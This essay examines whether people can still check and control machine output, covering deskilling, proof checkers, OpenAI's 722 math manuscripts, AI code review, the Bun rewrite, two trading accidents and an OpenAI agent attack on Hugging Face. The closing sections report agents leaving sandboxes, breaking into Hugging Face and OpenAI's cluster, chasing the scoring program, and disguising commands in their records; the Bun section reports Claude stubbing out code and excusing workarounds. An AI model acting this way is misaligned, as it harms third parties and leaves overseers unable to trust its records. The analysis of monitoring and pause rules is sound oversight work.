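People had the same worry about calculators, and researchers have had much longer to test it. In the *Journal for Research in Mathematics Education* in 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils often improved them. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), when regular use seemed to hold average pupils back. Aimee Ellington's 2003 analysis of 54 studies, published in the same journal, found that calculators did not hinder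 the development of mathematical skills and helped most when pupils could also use them in tests.

This is good evidence against a general rule that devices ruin the skills they replace. But most of these pupils were still learning arithmetic in the ordinary way. Calculator users also still have to decide what to calculate, whereas the students in Turkey could ask ChatGPT to do the whole problem.

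Forgetting how to do long division is mostly harmless. People can still check a calculator's answer by multiplying it back, using the same rounding and last-digit test that works for any multiplication. If they also lost that skill, they would have no way to catch a mistyped number.

Forgetting a skill that a device has replaced matters more when that skill overlaps with the one needed to check the device. The overlap is small for a calculator, but debugging an AI's code requires much of the same knowledge as writing it. In colonoscopy the overlap is nearly complete, because a doctor can notice a growth that the AI has missed only by finding it herself.

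Suppose an AI finds 90 per cent of growths and a doctor working alone finds 75 per cent. If they make their mistakes independently, the AI misses 10 per cent of the 25 per cent that the doctor misses, so together they miss 2.5 per cent. If the doctor gets out of practice and finds only 60 per cent, together they miss 4 per cent. The number of missed growths has risen by more than half, but the share found has fallen only from 97.5 to 96 per cent, which a hospital could easily overlook. If the AI then fails for a day without anyone noticing, the doctor misses 40 growths in 100 instead of 25.

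An experienced doctor or programmer can recover lost skills by practising. The problem is more serious for a profession whose beginners never learn to check the work. The people who now catch an AI's mistakes learned to do so before they had AI, and they will eventually retire. Employers can reduce this risk by having beginners attempt a task before they see the AI's answer, or by giving them hints first, but this takes longer and the output looks the same either way.

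Nobody knows how common this is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that AI companies' records show what people do with AI, but not whether they are getting better at doing it without AI. Controlled experiments do measure this, but only for small groups and particular tasks. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to separate tests of their ability, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. The Polish centres could detect a possible problem only because their trial switched the AI off on some days. A hospital that used it for every patient would have had no figures on how well its doctors performed without it.

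## Proofs and software produced faster than people can check them

Even people who can still check a machine's work need time to do it. In 2026 AI systems began producing more proofs and software than the available mathematicians and programmers could read. Mathematicians had already been arguing for fifty years about whether to accept work that nobody has read, ever since a computer first did an essential part of a famous proof.

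### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976. They showed that if some maps needed a fifth colour, the smallest of them would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of regions. Their computer then showed that the smallest such map could not contain any of these arrangements, so no map needs a fifth colour. The computer needed more than a thousand hours, and nobody could have repeated its work by hand.

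In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in the *Journal of Philosophy* that no mathematician could survey this proof, meaning read it through and see that each step follows. Mathematicians believed the computer's part because they trusted the machine and its program, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem had changed what "proof" means and let experimental evidence into mathematics.

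Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not what makes it one. If he was right, the practical question is whether a machine checks as reliably as a person does. In this case the machine may have done better. A student, Ulrich Schmidt, later went through some of what Appel and Haken had checked by hand and found a mistake, which they repaired.

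Paul Humphreys, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, generalized the problem in *Extending Ourselves* (2004). He argued that computers extend people's ability to calculate as microscopes extend their sight, so he accepted the starting point of the pencil argument. But he thought this extension has a drawback, which he called *epistemic opacity*. In a 2009 paper, he defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know everything about it that bears on whether its result is right. It is essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of this.

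A calculator is opaque to most of its users, though an engineer could explain every circuit. The thousand-hour computation is essentially opaque to everyone, even though each of its steps is simple. This counts against the claim that people can understand whatever their machines do. It matters less for control, because people can sometimes check a result without following the process, as when they check a multiplication by rounding the numbers. The check has to be both quick and reliable, and people now have such a check for proofs.

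### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, is the best known. Users write a statement in Lean's language and then a proof of it.

Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's library defines a number as even if it equals some whole number added to itself. So if *a* and *b* are even, *a* = *m* + *m* and *b* = *n* + *n*. The proof must supply a whole number that gives *a* + *b* when added to itself. That number is *m* + *n*, and the proof uses the rules for reordering a sum to show that *m* + *m* + *n* + *n* equals (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*). Lean's core, called the kernel, checks each step against the rule used and rejects the proof if any step doesn't match.

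The kernel does not have to find the proof, so it can be far simpler than whatever found it. A language model that writes Lean proofs makes plenty of mistakes, but a mistake in a proof only gets the proof rejected. People therefore need to trust only the kernel, which is thousands of lines of code that experts can read. Other programmers have written their own versions, so two separately written kernels can check the same proof.

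In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a checker of the same kind. Nobody could survey this proof either, but mathematicians could now trust a small general program that people had tested on many other proofs, instead of the programs Appel and Haken had written just for this theorem.

### What the checker leaves to people

Like the formal verification of software, a proof checker cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether the cubes of two positive whole numbers can add up to the cube of a third. They can't, but if she forgets to type "positive", a program can answer that 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The proof checker Lean will accept this, because it correctly answers the question she typed. This mistake is easy to notice, but a statement in research mathematics may rest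 on dozens of definitions, which rest on others, and an expert could take days to find a mistake in one of them.

Reading the statement is still much less work than reading the proof. A formal proof may run to many thousands of lines, while the statement and its new definitions fill a page or two.

It also cannot explain why a theorem is true. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubt about the result and came from people's wish to understand it. That wish is still unmet, since every known proof of the theorem relies on a computer. Understanding also has a practical use, because a mathematician who knows why a method works can guess where else it will work.

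### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calculates that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

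A complete Lean proof accompanies 42 per cent of the results, or about 156. The other 216 or so need human referees. If each took an expert two weeks, which is quick for a difficult paper, checking them all would take more than eight working years of one expert's time. Hundreds of experts could share the work, but few people are qualified to judge any one paper, and those who are have their own research to do.

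Some of those 216 results are probably wrong. The model failed on about 3,600 of its problems. If 1 per cent of those failures had produced a convincing false proof, OpenAI would have had about 36 to weed out, and any it missed would be among the results without a Lean proof. This is one reason for OpenAI to publish the record of failures, as Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked it to do, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain possibly serious errors.

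Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and undermined two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Leech and colleagues consider this number of repairs normal for research at this level.

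Nobody seems to have counted the results that independent mathematicians have confirmed. IBTimes' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that even for the results with Lean proofs, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

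#### A certificate for a different proof

An earlier OpenAI result shows how a Lean proof can mislead even if it is correct. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. It published a paper for people to read and a Lean version for software to check. According to Mint, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it.

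*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of Cambridge, compares the written proof with the Lean code. In at least one lemma, a smaller result that the main proof uses, the written proof claims more than the code proves, so the code does not guarantee that the written argument is right. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a machine has checked only the Lean proof, which almost nobody can read, and not the written proof that mathematicians can read.

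### What mathematicians have learned from the results

Some of the manuscripts did teach people something. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment from Roman Sauer, who has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found the trick, along with two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he thought "could not be farther apart". Sauer could understand what the model had done because he already knew the method, and he learned that it applies more widely than he had thought.

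Other specialists could not follow the solutions. Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that if it had reached him as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin", according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Part of the difficulty may be bad writing, which people can fix. The paper on the Riemann zeta function, among the most celebrated in the release, was edited to make it more readable.

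Careful reading also reveals problems that proof checkers don't test for, such as missing citations. Scientific American reports that when experts worked through a nearly 250-page paper on ten results OpenAI had announced in August, they found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Omitting a citation is unfair, and it also makes a machine's proof harder to absorb, because citations lead readers to the people who understand the idea best.

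Mathematicians disagree about whether this is good for them. Infobae quotes Michael Douglas of Harvard, who sees "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics, and the Association for Human Mathematics, which has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared the change to spending a lifetime learning to survive in a rainforest, then discovering a resort with a helipad and heated pools next door. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes an open letter in which more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that AI companies' race threatens the purpose of the subject.

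OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding the results, but on 26 October it announced three more, including a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A mathematician who read ten pages a day would need about 115 days to read it. OpenAI has kept this proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. The Hindustan Times reports that many at a Royal Society meeting that week criticized this kind of secrecy, which keeps other experts from looking for errors.

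The delay that worried Wiener does little harm in pure mathematics, because nobody has to use a theorem before they understand it, but companies start using new software immediately.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counts their *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before someone merges them.

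| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues credit AI with an increase by a factor of about 1.46. The extra work seems to have been real, since the typical pull request got longer and the number of new features rose faster than total output. But the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

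For every 100 pull requests early in 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. Reviewers commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the original 100, but the number that no person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment.

This does not appear to have caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are reasonable signs, but people undo a change only after noticing a problem, and fewer people were looking at the changes. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They also regard the company, which did not limit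 spending on AI tools, as a nearly ideal setting.

Writing more code doesn't necessarily give users more software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. The gap may arise because each release contains more than it used to. It would also arise if people still had to decide what to build, test it and approve it at about the old pace.

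#### How much people review elsewhere

Other studies also find people reading less of what AI writes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of it. That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor. But for the heaviest users of automation, whom the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent early in 2024 to below 30 per cent, or to 40 per cent in projects that were active throughout. Their work was therefore already getting less review before AI agents arrived.

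In open-source projects, which let outsiders propose changes, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got these changes through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for work done without AI. AI-written code also takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds than human-written code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) notes earlier reports that projects accept AI agents' changes less often than people's. That was not the case at the company studied by He and colleagues.

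People can stay in control of software without inspecting all of it, as someone who sees AI as a tool can point out. Programmers rightly trust the *compiler*, a program that translates their code into instructions for the processor, and almost nobody has read those instructions for a long time. But a compiler translates from a language with exact rules and handles the same line the same way every time, so millions of users have found most of its faults. A request in English to "add a refund page" has no exact meaning to preserve, and an AI may carry it out differently the next time.

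### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Translating a program from one programming language to another is closer to what a compiler does. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it mainly in a language called Zig and had grown tired of Bun's memory bugs. In May 2026 he had copies of a pre-release Claude model translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such bugs. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so Sumner was reporting on his employer's model.

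Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says the rewrite took 11 days from start to merge, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full draft took about two days and that none of it compiled at first. At ordinary prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and says that in practice nobody would have attempted it.

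The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Assuming a reading speed of 400 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about 167 eight-hour working days to read it. The Rust version had about 780,000 lines by July, which would take her another 244 days. Reading both would take her more than a year and a half. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, which would take her more than three hours to read.

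Sumner read much of the code but relied mainly on tests. Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million separate checks, written in a language that worked equally well with either version. The old program had passed them, so anything the new one failed was a fault in the translation. Two more copies of Claude also reviewed each change. They saw only the code, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to look for reasons it was wrong.

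Sumner's own most valuable contributions required little reading. When he told Claude to make the code compile, it replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Claude had also begun writing long comments to excuse its workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of excuses. Before merging, he checked that the tests were running and not being skipped. Without these precautions, the passing tests could have been weak evidence that the code worked.

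The translation introduced 19 bugs that he knows of, all since fixed, and the new version corrects 128 older ones. In one case, a line of Zig checked that the program was in the expected state and also did a small job. Rust leaves checks of that kind out of the finished product, so the job disappeared too, although everything worked in the version that programmers use for testing. In another, Claude had set a storage limit far too low and noted in a comment that the number was temporary. A person who reached that comment would probably have asked about it, but it was one line among hundreds of thousands.

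Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, which independently confirmed that the translation is in use. Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed when Claude Code switched to it in June. The translation is good evidence that one person can direct a huge job without reading most of the result. But it depended on an old program that defined the right behaviour and a large set of tests that people had built up over years, neither of which a new product has.

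### How much of its research Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its work on AI its models direct. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If the measure is sound, people at the company went from directing almost all of it to about three-quarters in six months.

There is reason to doubt the figure, because Anthropic defined the measure, applied it to itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The work that AI "leads" also includes work that people still supervise. The figure seems inconsistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers used AI largely as an assistant, though both could be true of different projects. It also doesn't show how closely people supervised the work, which matters more for control than who led it. A researcher who approves everything without reading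 it would count as a supervisor, as would one who questions every decision.

Independent people could rate a random sample of the same projects and compare their answers with Claude's. Without a comparison like this, readers have to rely on Claude alone, which is itself an AI, to judge how much AI is doing.

### Using one device to check another

One answer to these reading times is to have AI do the checking as well. Lean shows that this can work, since its kernel is also a device and nobody follows its work step by step. People trust the kernel because they can read its code and know exactly what it tests. It also works so differently from a language model that the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Bun's tests had some of the same advantages, because people had written down what the program should do before Claude translated it.

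AI reviewers that are copies of the same model can miss the same errors. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 changes, and a second copy catches 90 per cent of the errors it can recognize. If it can recognize all of them, 10 remain, and a third copy working independently would leave one. But if 40 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that every copy shares, the second copy catches 54 of the other 60, leaving 46. A third copy reduces this to about 41, and ten more would still leave 40. Hiding the writer's reasoning from the reviewers, as Sumner did, keeps them from repeating some of its mistakes, but it can't correct a misunderstanding they all share.

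A reviewer from another company may share fewer of these errors, but its user needs to find out how many it catches. She could plant 200 known faults in some code, count how many the reviewer finds, and record how often it raises false alarms. The results are good evidence about the kinds of faults she planted but weaker evidence about others, because she can only plant faults that somebody has thought of, and before the translation few people would have thought to plant a check that also did a job.

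Results from actual use are less informative. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared changes that GitHub's Copilot had reviewed with changes it had not. Reviewed changes by people were merged slightly faster than unreviewed ones, and reviewed changes by bots were merged about 21 per cent less often. Copilot may have stopped bad work by bots, or the bot changes it reviewed may have been worse to begin with. Merge rates don't measure whether Copilot's comments were correct.

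An AI reviewer is most useful when it points to a particular mistake. One of Sumner's reviewers found code that would release the same memory twice, which a programmer can confirm by reading a few lines. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* reports that an OpenAI model flagged the same problem with the lemma that it did, and a mathematician can confirm this by comparing the paper with the code at that point. In both cases the user can easily check the mistake without having to trust the reviewer.

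If the reviewer reports no errors, the user has nothing to examine, and a general verdict is hardly better. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, about the October results, it called at least one of the best-known "a serious hallucination". Either the model that wrote the proof was wrong or the model that judged it was, and it would take an expert to find out which.

A second device can also move the problem to where people are less likely to look. For the ten August results, the same OpenAI model found the arguments, helped people write them up and then formalized them, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Lean can check such a proof with complete reliability, but it can't check whether the model translated the problem correctly. A second model could check the translation, but then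 somebody would have to judge that model.

People can stop adding checkers once they reach something they can judge directly, such as a page of definitions or a test with a known answer. For about 156 of OpenAI's results, a few dozen specialists could probably read the formal statements in a few weeks, but most new software has no equivalent statements to read.

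## Cases in which devices acted before their users could stop them

A company can run software that nobody has read and still be in control of it, as long as someone notices when it goes wrong, works out what is happening and stops it in time. Accidents are a good test of whether people manage this, because investigators often reconstruct them minute by minute. Two well-documented accidents happened on the US stock market before today's language models existed. The programs involved followed rules that people had written and had no goals of their own.

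### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes, already down 4 per cent from the previous day, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of the summary of their report.

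At 2:32 p.m. a group of mutual funds started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of these contracts follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. If 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, it would aim to sell 900 a minute, and if 50,000 were traded, it would aim for 4,500.

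A rule that ties the speed of selling to trading volume works only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon there were few. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, took the first contracts and soon passed them back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. As the volume rose, the funds' program sold faster, and it finished the sale in 20 minutes. The same fund group had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

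The price of E-Mini contracts fell by about 3 per cent in the four minutes after 2:41, and by another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that this happens automatically when a cascade of waiting orders would move the price by more than a set amount, six index points for the E-Mini. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

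People saw the crash on their screens at once but had trouble understanding it. Many firms' trading systems had shut off automatically, and their staff had to work out whether the prices were real. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Others went back to trading by hand, but trading volume had risen almost tenfold and they could follow only some of the securities they normally traded.

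Regulators released preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and their final report after 147, according to the dates on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Almost five years later, according to Encyclopedia.pub, US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation, partly over orders he had placed just before the crash.

The exchange stopped the fall with a five-second pause in trading, months before anyone could explain the fall. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery. CME has an interest in saying so, but a presentation by the regulators, CFTC and SEC (2010), also dates the rebound from the pause. Five seconds is too short for most people to decide anything, so the pause probably helped largely by giving other programs time to reset.

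The funds' program kept selling after the pause, until about 2:51, while prices were rising. The pause covered only the futures contracts, and many individual shares kept falling after it. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40, including some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed, but they did not cancel sales made at half the earlier price.

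The trouble came from the way the programs affected one another, which no single user could see. It did not require a malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-Mini trade that day and on the three days before, and found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The funds' program also followed its rule exactly.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

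Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had an accident on 1 August 2012 caused by its own faulty program. The regulator's order, SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the morning in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. Before a new trading scheme began that day, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had turned it on. When orders for the new scheme reached the eighth server, they started the old function instead.

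The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order. But Knight had moved the code that counted the shares in 2005 and had not tested the function since, so it kept trading after orders were filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The machine was following instructions people had given it, as Samuel said machines do, but nobody at Knight remembered giving them.

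From 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function and reported an error. Staff could have acted before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. At the opening, senior employees saw an unusually large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

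By then they had noticed the problem but did not understand it. They searched for the fault while SMARS went on trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse, because those servers then began running the old function too.

Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS from the market at any time. But the SEC found that Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to do so, and a broker has good reason to hesitate before cutting off its customers. The staff seem to have looked for an explanation first, but they needed a rule for disconnecting the system before they had found one.

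A computer could have applied such a rule much faster. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If Knight had connected the account's $2 million limit to SMARS, the limit would have stopped the orders in roughly one second. A limit that low might also have interrupted ordinary business, but a $200 million limit would still have stopped the orders in less than a minute and a half.

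Knight had received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight reacted "narrowly", in the words of the SEC's order, by fixing that fault without asking whether other systems could send orders by mistake.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Unlike the programs in these two cases, AI agents can look for ways around a limit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how a large group of them did so in July 2026, while the company was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products do. The agents worked in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another, but they found ways to do both through an internal service that supplied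 them with software.

OpenAI also invited outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board that one agent had set up, and between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

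OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. The last column shows how many days earlier each event happened.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for others | 69 |
| 26 May | An agent gets unauthorized internet access | 55 |
| 4 July | Agents' activity causes an outage of the internal service | 16 |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents set up a new message board | 12 |
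| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 9 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 4 |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation | 1 |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI. The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach, who cites the company's timeline.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access, but the managers who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant this was. Their security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and then the tests resumed. Like Knight's staff, they stepped in before they understood the problem, and it came back the same day. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several warnings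 that the company missed or did not act on.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. From 13 July the agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. An alert came that day, and OpenAI began stopping the tests.

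Hugging Face did better, although it did not control the agents or know whose they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts through the company's security data helped detect the intrusion. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. At a minute per event, this would have taken one person about seven weeks of full-time work.

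This supports Deutsch's argument that people can use the same technology to keep up, with two reservations. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and staff had to switch to a model they could run themselves. The attack also took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

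The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with cybersecurity tests, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). But they also obtained passwords and high-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, so they could have done much more harm if they had been looking for something else.

#### Why the agents did it

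Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the board. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the answers without solving the problems, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were found, so the agents could have submitted the ones they already had, and breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing.

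Investigators learned this from the agents' written reasoning, and no one could have inferred it by looking at the attack from outside. There was so much reasoning to read that they relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI systems to analyse it. The agents had also experimented with falsifying the records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had in places disguised which command it had run by making it look like another. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that these were small tests and easy to spot, and that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But if a device can alter its own records, that is a serious problem for a user who depends on them to understand it.

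### Badly built tests and forbidden actions

An agent can do harm because people set up its test badly. If engineers mean to give it a practice target but connect it to a real company's computer, it may attack that company while following its instructions exactly, just as Knight's program followed its own. Engineers can prevent this by checking the setup. But an agent can also recognize a limit and go past it, and a correct setup may not be enough to prevent that.

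The Hugging Face attack was mostly of the second kind. OpenAI had not given these agents internet access, and some recognized that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another stopped because it had no permission to run code there, then resumed when a third agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical."

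However, OpenAI contributed by giving the agents hacking tasks that many of them could not complete and by weakening their safeguards. A supervisor who did the same to employees would share the blame, but would still expect them not to break into another company.

Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. The Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, which suggests the first kind. But according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR describes similar incidents at Anthropic as agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, which suggests the second. Both descriptions may be right, since an agent can find a gap that an engineer left by mistake.

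In another case, access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 became known only in August. The delay was between 32 and 91 days, whereas Hugging Face announced the July attack five days after the agents broke in. Victims have less reason to look for an intrusion that does not disrupt anything.

### What people did stop

OpenAI uses AI to monitor its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. These monitors might have prevented the attack, but OpenAI had not turned them on for the tests in question. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be too favourable, because OpenAI made the claim after using hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim, since the independent investigation did not cover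 safeguards.

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Knight Capital needed a rule like this, which requires people to stop when they don't understand what is happening. The 30-minute limit suits some devices better than others. At the average rate of its losses, Knight would have lost just over $300 million in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

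Ordinary product safeguards also seem to make a large difference. OpenAI reran the test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT and found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that known methods would have prevented the attack. The result is encouraging for people who use the finished products, but less so for the period before release, when developers deliberately remove safeguards to find out what a model can do.

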